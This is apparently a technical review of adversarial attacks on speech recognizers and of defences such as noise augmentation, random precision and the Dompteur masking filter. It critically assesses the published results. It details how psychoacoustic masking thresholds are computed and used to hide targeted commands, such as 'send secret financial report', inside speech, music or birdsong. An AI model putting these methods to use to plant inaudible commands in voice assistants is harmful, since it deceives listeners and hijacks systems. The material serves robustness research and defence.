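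The radii also mean little without the amplitude scale. Park and colleagues' figures imply that they scaled recordings to an RMS level of 1, which is 20 times the level of the reference clip. Noise with σ = 0.01 is 40 dB below the signal at that level, but only 14 dB below the speech in the reference clip. Clipping the noisy audio to the range −1 to 1 would hardly affect the reference clip, but it cuts off many peaks in recordings this loud. Clipping reduced the share of keywords that the classifier got right with a nonzero radius from 92% to 80%.

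Olivier and Raj proved a weaker statement for transcription. If a noisy copy of the audio gives a transcript within a WER limit k of a chosen sentence s with probability p above one half, that probability stays above one half under any perturbation smaller than R. The transcript may still change within the limit k. In their procedure, s is the recognizer's own output, so a consistently wrong transcript could also be certified. They computed no certificates because each sentence would take tens of thousands of passes through the recognizer.

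### Noise in training only

Developers often add background noise to training speech to prepare a recognizer for traffic and chatter. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether this also helps against attackers. They trained four architectures on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: on the original audio, with playback speed varied by up to 5%, and with speed changes, recorded background noise and echo together. They attacked each model on 300 recordings with Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, using up to 3,000 iterations. Each table cell gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's exact phrase and the segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

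| Architecture | No augmentation | Speed | Speed, noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 100%, 18.5 dB | 99.6%, 14.1 dB | 100%, 18.3 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 5,000 word pieces | 88%, 9.3 dB | 86%, 9.5 dB | 74%, 6.7 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 1,000 word pieces | 98%, 19.4 dB | 99.6%, 18.8 dB | 96%, 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 100%, 28.9 dB | 100%, 27.2 dB | 100%, 27.6 dB |

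With full augmentation, the attack needed about 3 dB more noise on the recurrent models and 1 dB more on the Transformer. For wav2vec 2.0, speed changes alone made a difference of more than 4 dB, which disappeared when the team added noise and echo, so noise can't explain it. Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as a standard part of training. That is sensible for noisy speech, where the first recurrent model's WER fell from 19.5% to 11.5%, but it protects only slightly against attackers.

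These recognizers add no randomness at inference, so an attack using each model's own gradients tests the whole defence. However, the team used only one attack, which failed on 12% of recordings even against an unaugmented model. The SNRs are also averages over all 300 attempts, including failures.

A failed attack can still ruin the transcript. In an example on the demonstration page for *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, a speaker says "but you know more about that than I do sir". The attacker wanted the transcript to read "yes my dear Watson I have solved the mystery", and the fully augmented model output "yes my dear child I am afraid of the elements". This counts as a failed attack when the success rate is calculated.

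### Changing the arithmetic

Pizarro and colleagues (2026) randomize the recognizer's arithmetic without changing the audio. A network can calculate in 32-bit numbers or in one of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which round differently. They choose a format at random for each recording, which requires no retraining. Clean WER stays the same for most models, and Whisper's remains at about 2%.

The attack is sensitive to rounding. All 100 perturbations built for the 32-bit version of Whisper produced the attacker's phrase in that format, but only 28 did when the same model ran in FP16, and only 39 in BF16. A random choice among the three formats still picks the one the attack was built for a third of the time, and overall about 56% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 61% for the CTC model. The paper measures WER against the attacker's phrase, so these results do not show how often the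 recognizer correctly transcribed what the speaker said.

Those attacks were not adaptive. Pizarro and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that minimized the average loss over all three formats, and it succeeded on every recording. On German speech, its segmental SNR was between 17.4 and 18.8 dB, compared with 19.0 to 20.0 dB for attacks built for a single format. Random precision therefore lowered the SNR of an informed attack by only 1 to 2.4 dB, and a stronger attack could only reduce that difference.

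They also combined precision changes with a detector that flags recordings on which the recognizer is unusually uncertain. To evade the stronger combination, the attack needed noise close to the level of the speech, with a segmental SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. This result is much less certain, because the adaptive attack also had to satisfy the detector and ran for only 1,000 iterations, a quarter as many as the ordinary attacks. A better-tuned attack might evade the detector with much less noise.

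## Masking thresholds and perturbations hidden under speech

Peak and energy limits apply equally to pauses and loud vowels, so researchers who want inaudible perturbations instead use a limit based on human hearing. For each moment and frequency in a recording, they calculate how loud an added sound can be before people hear it over the speech, and they keep the perturbation below that level.

The calculation relies on frequency masking, in which a loud sound, the masker, makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. The masking threshold is the level those quieter sounds must exceed to be heard. MP3 encoders use these thresholds to decide which details to discard, and attackers use them to decide where to add sound.

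### Computing the threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the full masking-threshold calculation as part of an attack on Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recognizer from Google. The program cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), starting a new window every 512 samples. A Fourier transform then splits each window into 1,025 frequency bins, 7.8 Hz apart. Each bin in each window has its own limit on the perturbation, so the reference clip, with 309 full windows, has about 317,000 limits, while an L-infinity budget has one.

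The next step gives each bin a level in decibels:

p(k) = 10 × log10(|s(k) / 2048|²)

level(k) = 96 − max p + p(k)

Here s(k) is the Fourier transform output for bin k. The second line shifts all the values so that the loudest component is at 96 dB. This is necessary because masking depends on how loud the sound is at the ear, and an audio file doesn't specify the playback volume.

In the printed formula, the maximum covers only the bins of a single window. This would raise even the faint background of a pause to 96 dB and give the pause as high a limit as a shout. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, instead take one maximum over the whole recording and set it to 95 dB. Qin and colleagues' program presumably uses a single maximum as well, and the example below does.

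The program then picks the maskers. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, and it must be the strongest component within half a Bark. (The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.) It must also exceed the threshold in quiet, the faintest level that a listener can hear in silence, which depends on the frequency F in kilohertz:

quiet(F) = 3.64 × F^−0.8 − 6.5 × exp(−0.6 × (F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 × F⁴

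The threshold of hearing in quiet is 40 dB at 50 Hz and about −5 dB at 3,000 Hz. The masker's level P is the combined power of its frequency bin and the two neighbouring bins.

Each masker hides sounds on both sides of it, and less so the farther away they are. For a masker at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of d Barks is

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 × b + spread(d)

Below the masker's frequency, where d is negative, the spread is 27 × d, so the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. Above it, the spread is (−27 + 0.37 × max(P − 40, 0)) × d, so the threshold falls more slowly when the masker is loud. The program converts the thresholds of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, adds them, and converts the sum back to decibels.

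Suppose one window of the reference clip contains only a tone at 1,000 Hz. The tone's bin has a level of 78.2 dB and each neighbouring bin has a level of 72.2 dB, and the three levels combine to P = 80 dB. The tone lies at 8.5 on the Bark scale, so the threshold at its own frequency is 80 − 6.0 − 2.3 ≈ 71.6 dB (the terms shown are rounded). Above that frequency, the threshold's slope is −27 + 0.37 × 40 = −12.2 dB per Bark.

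| Frequency | Threshold from the tone | Threshold in quiet | Combined threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | −30 dB | 6.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| 900 Hz | 53.8 dB | 3.8 dB | 53.8 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 71.6 dB | 3.4 dB | 71.6 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 57.1 dB | 2.7 dB | 57.1 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 15.6 dB | −0.2 dB | 15.7 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | −35 dB | −3.4 dB | −3.4 dB |

The tone masks much at 1,200 Hz but nothing at 4,000 Hz, where audibility depends only on the threshold in quiet. Real speech has many maskers at once, which together cover much more of its spectrum.

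Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone. Because noise-like sounds mask better than pure tones, this lowers the threshold and makes the calculation more conservative.

### Steering the gradient under the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues were the first to use masking thresholds to attack a speech recognizer, the open-source hybrid system Kaldi. In a hybrid recognizer, a neural network estimates which speech sounds are present in each short frame of audio, and a separate search through a graph of pronunciations and word sequences picks the sentence.

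The attack first finds the time alignment that best fits the attacker's phrase to the existing audio. It makes the Fourier transform part of the network, so the gradient passes through the spectrum on its way back to the waveform. At the spectrum, the attack multiplies each frequency bin's gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the perturbation approaches the masking threshold. A setting λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a given number of decibels.

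The table shows the results for speech after 500 steps. The last column is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the thresholds.

| Allowed excess λ | WER against the attacker's phrase | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 50 dB | 7.0% | 6.7 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.4% | 5.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
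| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Even with λ at zero, the perturbation exceeds the thresholds by 3 dB on average. The factor slows changes to a bin that has reached its limit, but it doesn't remove any excess, and changing one bin also affects its neighbours. The method therefore steers the perturbation toward bins where speech hides it, but doesn't enforce a budget.

Given more steps, up to 5,000, and with λ at 40 dB, the attack missed the exact phrase for only 2 of 100 speech clips. Running 500 steps on a ten-second clip took less than two minutes on a six-core desktop processor.

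Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproof room. In the first, 22 non-native English speakers typed what they heard. Their WER was 12.59% on original recordings and 12.61% on attacked ones. Nobody noticed the hidden phrase, and nobody recognized the perturbation as speech when it was played alone.

The second test measured how good the recordings sounded. Thirty listeners, three of whom failed the built-in checks, rated versions of nine clips from 0 to 100. Three clips were speech, three were music and three were birdsong. The listeners rated the versions made with thresholds above the version made without, but usually below the original. The attacked recordings were as easy to understand as the originals, but listeners could often tell in a direct comparison that something had changed.

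### A loud search, then a quiet one

Qin and colleagues put the threshold into the loss instead. Their attack minimizes

network loss for the attacker's phrase + α × average over all bins of max(level of δ − threshold, 0)

The second term is a hinge penalty that is zero for any bin below its threshold and grows with the excess above it. The weight α sets how much hiding the perturbation matters compared with producing the phrase.

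Minimizing this sum from scratch didn't work well. With no limit on the perturbation's size, the search tends to find a large one that produces the target phrase, and it is very hard to bring that perturbation under the thresholds while the recognizer keeps writing the phrase. The penalty also doesn't guide the search at the start, because it is zero everywhere while δ is small.

The attack begins with 1,000 steps of a search like Carlini and Wagner's, with the penalty's weight α at zero and a shrinking L-infinity bound that starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, or 0.061 of full scale. The second stage starts from the resulting perturbation, removes the L-infinity bound and runs 4,000 steps with the penalty. α starts at 0.05. Every 20th step, the attack raises α by a fifth if the recognizer still outputs the target phrase, and every 50th step, it lowers α by a fifth if the recognizer doesn't.

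The implementation compares powers instead of decibels because the logarithm made the optimization unstable. This may matter for pauses. A perturbation at 73 dB where the threshold is 70 dB is penalized about 10,000 times as much as one at 30 dB where the threshold is 0 dB. The second is much easier to hear, because it exceeds the threshold by 30 dB instead of 3 dB, but the penalty has little effect on it.

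The attack made Lingvo transcribe all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings tried exactly as their target sentences, which were about as long as the originals. On clean audio, Lingvo got only 58.6% of the original sentences completely right (a WER of 4.47%). Qin and colleagues don't report a peak level or an SNR for the finished perturbations, so the listening test is the only measure of distortion.

### What listeners noticed

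For the test, they took 100 of the recordings and also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on them with the same target sentences. They recruited 80 people online and removed 3 who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person made 20 comparisons over headphones in one of three experiments and could replay the audio as often as they liked.

| Experiment | Clean recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Hidden attack |
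|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a single recording contains noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picks the clean recording as the more natural of a pair | – | 82% | 66% |
| Says that the recording is identical to the clean one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

In a head-to-head comparison, listeners preferred the hidden attack to Carlini and Wagner's 83% of the time.

The first row is closest to a real attack, because a victim hears one recording and has no original to compare it with. In that test, the hidden attack scored within four points of clean audio, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second row is harder to reconcile with the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title, because listeners picked the clean recording 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also got about three percentage points better at spotting attacks in the second half of the session, so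 a trained listener might do better still.

The perturbations are much less noticeable than those of the 2018 attack, and some people can still hear them. (A version built to survive playback in a room was far easier to hear.)

### Not a smaller norm ball

Many perturbations hidden under speech are large in the L-infinity sense, so a masking budget is not simply a stricter version of the earlier ones. Training a recognizer against L-infinity perturbations therefore does not ensure that it will resist hidden ones.

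Suppose the strongest component of the reference clip is a tone at 1,000 Hz with an amplitude of 0.1. The program sets the tone's bin to 96 dB, and the threshold there is 6.6 dB lower, the same gap as in the worked example. An attacker can therefore add a component there with an amplitude of 0.047, or about 1,530 on the 16-bit scale. That is 21 times the cap of 0.0022 that Nafez and colleagues used in their 27 dB test.

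During a silent pause in the same clip, the L-infinity cap allows a whistle at 3,000 Hz with an amplitude of 0.0022, which the program would place at 63 dB. The threshold there is −5 dB, so the whistle is about 67 dB too loud. To stay hidden, its amplitude would have to be about 0.000001, a thirtieth of a single step on the 16-bit scale. Background noise in real pauses raises the threshold, but the perturbation would still have to stay under that noise.

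Neither budget contains the other, so training on one leaves out some perturbations that the other allows. Training a recognizer at 0.0022 leaves out the loud changes that a vowel can mask. Training only on hidden perturbations would leave out almost all changes in the pauses, where an attacker who doesn't mind a faint hiss could add them.

An L2 budget has the same problem. In Schönherr and colleagues' tests, successful perturbations had an average SNR of 19.4 dB with λ at zero and 21.8 dB with λ at 20, compared with 15.9 dB without thresholds. On the reference clip, the first two figures correspond to norms of 2.1 and 1.6, well outside the radius of 0.63 that 30 dB allows. The attack needed that much energy even though it was designed to hide the perturbation. This fits Mousavi and colleagues' tests at 30 dB, where the hearing-shaped attack performed weakly.

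### The assumed volume and the assumed listener

All these thresholds depend on the choice of 96 dB, which is the dynamic range of 16-bit audio (about 6 dB per bit) and has little to do with how people listen. Ordinary conversation reaches a listener at roughly 60 dB.

Playing the recording more quietly can make the perturbation audible, even though the perturbation gets quieter too. In the example with the 80 dB tone, the threshold at 1,200 Hz was 57 dB, and the attacker may have added sound right up to that level. If the listener turns the volume down by 30 dB, the tone drops to 50 dB and the added sound to 27 dB. But a quieter tone masks a narrower range. Above the tone's frequency, the threshold now falls by 23 dB per Bark instead of 12, so at 1,200 Hz it is only 14 dB, which the added sound exceeds by 13 dB.

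Turning up the volume can make a perturbation audible during pauses in speech. A whistle at −5 dB is inaudible in silence, but raising the volume by 20 dB brings it to 15 dB, which a listener in a quiet room could hear.

The shift also makes the budget sensitive to single loud events, as the peak-relative limit was. If a door slam is 6 dB stronger than anything in the speech, the slam is set to 96 dB and all the speech ends up 6 dB lower than it would be without the slam. The threshold in quiet stays the same, so the attacker can add 6 dB more noise to the pauses relative to the speech.

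Later attacks have mostly kept the convention. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, from the same year as Qin and colleagues' paper, uses a threshold from the MPEG audio standard, and *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) repeats the 96 dB step for systems that identify who is speaking. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) replaced that step with a fixed conversion from digital amplitude to sound pressure, so quiet recordings get a smaller budget. The conversion still assumes a volume setting.

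The thresholds also describe an average listener, but people's hearing varies. Schwarzer and colleagues noted that listeners had detected attacks built on the standard thresholds, so they lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the allowed amplitude to a quarter. They also added masking over time, because a loud sound hides faint ones for up to about 100 milliseconds after it and, more weakly, for about 20 milliseconds before it.

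Fifteen audio researchers tried to tell attacked recordings from unattacked ones, with the masking thresholds lowered by 16 dB. They were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was not significant under a conservative statistical test, but some participants did much better than others. With so few people and only 12 pairs of recordings, the experiment can't rule out that a careful listener would hear the noise.

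### Adding an energy limit

A budget can combine a masking threshold with a limit on energy. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) did this in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, which attacks the software that removes background noise from calls and hearing aids. The attacker wants the cleaned-up output to contain a different sentence from the one the speaker said. The attack scales the gradient as Schönherr and colleagues did in 2018, with the same setting λ, and shrinks the perturbation back to an L2 radius ε after each of 150 steps.

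The table shows results, averaged over 100 pairs of recordings, for a network that predicts clean speech directly. The WER measures how much Whisper's transcript of the output differs from the attacker's sentence. POLQA, a quality score like PESQ, compares the input before and after the attack, and higher scores mean less audible damage.

| λ | ε | WER against the attacker's sentence | POLQA | SNR |
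|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 10 | 20% | 2.98 | 10.0 dB |
| 20 dB | 10 | 20% | 3.19 | 12.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 10 | 49% | 3.05 | 12.1 dB |
| 0 dB | 10 | 137% | 2.55 | 7.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 15 | 17% | 2.26 | 5.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 6 | 45% | 4.03 | 21.2 dB |
| 20 dB | 3 | 117% | 4.59 | 32.5 dB |

Tightening the masking setting from 40 dB to 0 ruined the attack and left the sound quality lower than before. Tightening the energy limit from 15 to 3 also ruined the attack, but it raised the quality score from 2.26 to 4.59. In this experiment, the energy limit determined how audible the perturbation was.

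This evidence against masking thresholds is weaker than it looks. The scaled gradient doesn't enforce the thresholds, so an attack that can't fit its noise below them can keep adding noise above them until it reaches the energy limit. The original recordings were also noisy, and POLQA is no substitute for human listeners. Still, the table suggests that anyone who wants quiet perturbations for training shouldn't rely on a scaled gradient alone.

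### What masking would cost inside training

The thresholds would be the easy part of using masking in adversarial training, because they depend only on the clean recording and a trainer can compute them once and store them. For the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, with the window sizes above and 32-bit numbers, they would take up about 440 gigabytes. A trainer who also varies the speed of the recordings or adds background noise would have to compute them again for each altered recording.

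The penalty is a bigger obstacle. Qin and colleagues adjust its weight separately for each recording, depending on whether the recognizer has output the chosen phrase. Training usually uses untargeted attacks, which have no chosen phrase, so the trainer would need another rule for deciding when a perturbation is damaging enough to be made quieter. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the perturbation stays below the threshold. If the attack stops early, some of it may still be above, and the network would then train on sounds outside the stated budget.

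Taking more attack steps also lengthens training. Nafez and colleagues' ten-step attacks added about 2.5 hours to each pass through 30 hours of audio. At the same speed, 5,000 steps would add 1,250 hours, or 52 days, per pass.

That figure overstates the problem, because Qin and colleagues' attack uses most of its steps to make the perturbation quieter while keeping the recognizer's output at an exact target sentence. Training needs only errors within a fixed limit, which PGD can produce given a projection onto that limit.

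Schwarzer and colleagues found a simple one. After each gradient step, their program takes the spectrum of the perturbation and multiplies every bin by

min(1, 10^((threshold − level of δ) / 20))

A bin at 63 dB with a threshold of 57 dB has its magnitude multiplied by 0.5, and a bin already below its threshold stays unchanged. The program keeps the phase (the timing of each component) and converts the result back to a waveform. The result may not be the nearest allowed perturbation, so this isn't strictly a projection. Because the windows overlap, converting back can also push some bins slightly over the threshold again. Each step adds only a Fourier transform and its inverse, which take little compute compared with a pass through a large network.

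They also used it to compare five kinds of limit on the perturbation, attacking one denoiser on one recording and tuning most of the limits so that the attack did the same damage. Under simple L-infinity and L2 limits on the spectrum, the attack needed perturbations that were easier to hear. Without masking over time, the thresholds had to be 3.6 dB higher for the attack to work equally well. These comparisons rely on the team's own listening to a single example, though readers can play the samples online.

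It is unknown whether ten such steps would be enough for training. Schwarzer and colleagues used between 5,000 and 20,000 steps per recording to attack denoisers, which took about an hour on a recent graphics card.

An earlier attack, described in *Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021), rescales each gradient step so that its spectrum matches the masking thresholds, then adds it to the recording. After 1,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen phrase every time on DeepSpeech and 76% of the time on Wav2Letter, a recognizer that works directly on the waveform. Of 100 listeners, 80 found all six attacked clips less noisy than their counterparts from Carlini and Wagner's attack. But the published algorithm limits only the individual steps, so their sum could exceed the thresholds, and the listeners never compared the attacked clips with the originals.

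A trainer could also make masked perturbations without gradients. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) find the components of a recording that other sounds in it already mask, and either raise them to the masking threshold or delete them. They report that this is 312 times faster than a white-box targeted attack. One version finds the most important frames by silencing each frame in turn and transcribing the recording again each time, which would take a lot of compute in training. The version that alters every frame doesn't use the network and would add little compute. However, its perturbations are not chosen to raise the loss, so training on them would be closer to training on random noise than to adversarial training, and training on random noise alone gave only slight protection against targeted attacks.

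Nobody appears to have published a recognizer adversarially trained on a masking budget. The closest work is *Dompteur* (2021), which uses masking thresholds to filter the recognizer's input.

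## Dompteur, a recognizer trained on what people can hear

Attackers use masking thresholds to find places where speech will hide a perturbation. A defender can use the same thresholds to delete whatever is hidden there before the recognizer processes it. *Dompteur* applies this defense to Kaldi, the hybrid system that Schönherr and colleagues had attacked in 2018. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained the recognizer without attacks and set no perturbation budget in their threat model. They accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them audible to people.

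### Why the team sets no budget

Eisenhofer and colleagues start from the fact that an attacker with no limit on the perturbation δ can replace the recording with someone speaking the command. No defence can therefore block every input that produces the attacker's phrase without also blocking ordinary speech. Other teams respond by limiting δ, but Eisenhofer and colleagues leave it unlimited.

The threat model otherwise assumes a strong attacker, who knows the model's parameters, its training data and the defence, feeds audio directly to the recognizer as a file, and wants it to output one chosen phrase. The team dismisses untargeted attacks as fairly easy to carry out and less threatening.

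The argument is sound, but a defence without a perturbation budget still needs a measure of success. Dompteur's measure is the loudness of the noise in successful attacks, so the result depends on how strongly the team optimized its own attack for quiet noise.

### Two filters

The first filter splits the audio into short frames and frequency bins and compares each bin with its masking threshold, which comes from the MPEG-1 audio standard. For frame n and bin k, the filter multiplies the spectrum by a mask M:

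M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

S is the level of the sound, H is the threshold and Φ is an offset in decibels. At Φ = 0, the filter deletes sound that is inaudible according to the model of hearing. A negative Φ keeps some inaudible sound, and a positive Φ also deletes some sound that people can hear. In the earlier example of a tone at 1,000 Hz, the threshold at 1,200 Hz was 57 dB. At Φ = 0, the filter would delete a 50 dB component at 1,200 Hz and keep a 60 dB one. At Φ = 12, the cut-off would rise to 69 dB and the filter would delete both, although a listener could hear the 60 dB component.

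The second filter is a band-pass that keeps only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 Hz. Audio sampled at 16 kHz contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, while the human voice lies mostly between 300 and 5,000 Hz. (As printed, the paper's formula for this filter would delete the speech band and keep the rest.)

Both filters run during training as well as in use, because otherwise the recognizer would receive audio unlike its training data. They add little computation, but the acoustic model has to be trained from scratch. Like the perturbation budget in adversarial training, Φ must be fixed before training and trades accuracy on clean speech for robustness.

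### What the filters cost on clean speech

The team trained on about 81 hours of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 333 recordings totaling 42 minutes. Unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate (WER) of 5.90%. The band-pass filter alone lowered it to 5.55%. With both filters, WER was 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14, the latter about a third higher than unmodified Kaldi's.

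The improvement from the band-pass filter may be luck. The team tried dozens of cut-off combinations, trained three models for each, and reported the best model on the test set. At normal reading speed, the 42-minute test set has around 6,000 words, so the 0.35-point improvement is only about 20 words.

They also fed filtered audio to the unmodified Kaldi, and its WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur's WER rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% when they turned its masking filter off. They conclude that ordinary recognizers rely on sound that people can't hear. This is plausible, but Kaldi had never trained on spectra with holes in them, so the unfamiliar input could have caused some of the added errors.

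### Segmental SNR

To measure the noise in successful attacks, the team cuts each recording into segments of 16 milliseconds, or 256 samples, computes the SNR of each in decibels, and averages the results:

segmental SNR = (10 / K) × sum over the K segments of log10(energy of x / energy of δ)

Suppose half of the reference clip's 625 segments are speech and half are pauses with a background level of 0.002. For the whole clip to have an RMS level of 0.05, the speech segments must have a level of 0.071. With steady noise at 0.005, the SNR is then 23 dB in the speech and −8 dB in the pauses. The segmental SNR is the average of these, 7.5 dB, although the SNR of the whole clip is 20 dB.

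Segmental SNR reflects noise in pauses better than ordinary SNR does, but it is usually much lower for the same sound, so the two can't be compared directly. Both ignore frequency, and the team treats segmental SNR as only a rough guide to what people hear.

### An attack that knows about the filters

The original masking attack, which hides its noise below the hearing thresholds, failed against Dompteur every time because one of Dompteur's filters deletes that noise. The team therefore built an adaptive attack that does not hide its noise. It computes gradients through both filters and sets the gradient to zero for every component they delete, so the search is directed at sound that reaches the network.

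They attacked 50 recordings of about five seconds each, always with the target "send secret financial report". Each attack ran for up to 2,000 steps at four learning rates, which control how far the search moves at each step. The table averages the quietest successful attack on each recording, leaving out recordings where no attack succeeded. It also gives the highest segmental SNR of any successful attack.

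| Recognizer | Clean WER | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB | 14.4 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hiding | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB | 18.5 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB | 10.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB | 5.5 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB | 3.2 dB |
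| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB | −13.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – | – |

If the ratio were the same in every segment of the reference clip, the noise would have an RMS level of 0.018 for the hidden attack on Kaldi and 0.034 for Dompteur at Φ = 0. For Dompteur at Φ = 12, it would be 0.30, six times the level of the speech.

An attacker who can choose the recording cares more about the last column than about the mean. At Φ = 6, the attacker's best recording needed about as much noise as the average recording did on the unprotected system.

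The attack failed in all 50 attempts at Φ = 14, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and a better attack might succeed more often.

The adaptive attack's gradients also don't show when making a deleted component louder would help, because the mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1, which makes the gradient for that component zero. The *Dompteur* code recomputes the thresholds only after a set number of steps. At the lowest learning rate, the attack succeeded on all 50 recordings against Kaldi but on only 31 against Dompteur at Φ = 0. At the highest, it succeeded on 49 against Dompteur. This is what one would expect if small steps left components below the thresholds and large steps moved them above. An attacker could replace the abrupt switch with a smooth one when computing gradients, but the team did not try this.

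### Where the 24 decibels come from

The paper's main result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the gap between 8.71 dB for the hidden attack on Kaldi and −15.62 dB for Dompteur at Φ = 12. Two attacks succeeded at that setting, so the Dompteur figure is the average of two values, −13.56 and −17.69 dB.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of attack, one that hides its noise and one that doesn't. When neither side's attack hides its noise, the gap is 21.4 dB. At Φ = 0, which removes only inaudible sound, the gap is 5.4 dB against the attack that hides its noise and 2.4 dB against the one that doesn't.

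The learning rate accounts for much of what remains. The next table gives the number of successes and the mean segmental SNR without hiding at three of the four rates.

| Learning rate | Kaldi | Dompteur, Φ = 0 | Dompteur, Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50, 5.8 dB | 31, 6.0 dB | 0 |
| 0.5 | 49, −8.5 dB | 48, −3.8 dB | 1, −13.6 dB |
| 1 | 50, −13.7 dB | 49, −7.4 dB | 1, −17.7 dB |

Large steps produce loud noise even against the unprotected recognizer. At Φ = 12, only large steps worked, and the noise was just 4 to 5 dB louder than the same steps produced on Kaldi. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, this one does not reduce the noise once the recognizer outputs the phrase, so the two successes at Φ = 12 may contain far more noise than they needed.

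The defence still helps. Small steps, which give quiet attacks on Kaldi, failed on all 50 recordings at Φ = 12, and the averages leave out the hardest recordings because no attack on them succeeded. But the figure of 24 dB depends on one setting and two recordings, so it doesn't establish a minimum amount of noise that every attacker must add.

### Cutting the band does little by itself

The team also tested the band-pass filter without masking, on 20 recordings per setting. The mean segmental SNR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB whether the band was 300 to 7,000 Hz or only 500 to 3,000 Hz. The attacker moved the noise into the frequencies that were left. Narrow bands did lower the number of successful attacks, to 11 or 12 of 20 when the upper cut-off was 3,000 Hz.

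Low-pass filters, which remove only high frequencies, look better in tests where the attacker doesn't know about them. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, trained a small spoken-digit recognizer with a 7,000 Hz filter on its input. Its clean WER was 0.80%, compared with 0.79% without the filter, and its WER measured against the attacker's target digits rose from 10% to 44%. They left adaptive attacks to later work. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) also reports that low-pass filters give some protection against an attack that suppresses Whisper's entire transcript. *AudioFool* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows the band can restrict the search to it.

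### Music and birdsong

An attacker may prefer to hide a command in sound that contains no words. The team repeated the attack on 50 music clips and 50 recordings of birds.

| Recognizer | Birdsong | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without hiding | 50 of 50, 11.8 dB | 45 of 50, 23.3 dB |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 5 of 50, 17.8 dB | 3 of 50, 28.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50, 9.6 dB | 50 of 50, 26.4 dB |
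| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 31 of 50, −2.2 dB | 45 of 50, 16.0 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 5 of 50, −12.3 dB | 3 of 50, 1.9 dB |

At Φ = 0, more attacks hidden in music succeeded against Dompteur than against Kaldi, with about 3 dB less noise. At Φ = 6, attacks hidden in music still worked on 45 clips, at a mean of 16 dB.

The team warns that segmental SNR gives music misleadingly good scores because music's loudness varies so much, and reports that the attacked music clips sound about as distorted as the others. If so, the measure behind the headline result can't be used to compare different kinds of audio.

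### 355 listeners

For the listening test, the team recruited 355 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $3 for about 20 minutes. Participants used their own computers, with headphones or loudspeakers, and rated sounds from 0 to 100. They heard six sets of clips, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, the hidden attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version called the anchor. The team excluded anyone who couldn't tell the anchor from the original.

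Differences among the six versions accounted for about 77% of the variation in ratings. Listeners rated the original highest, the attacks lower, and the anchor lowest, whether they used headphones or loudspeakers. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings.

The main statistical test checks only whether the six versions differ, and these include the original and the anchor, which the team designed to differ. It doesn't test whether the attack at Φ = 0 sounds worse than the hidden attack on Kaldi.

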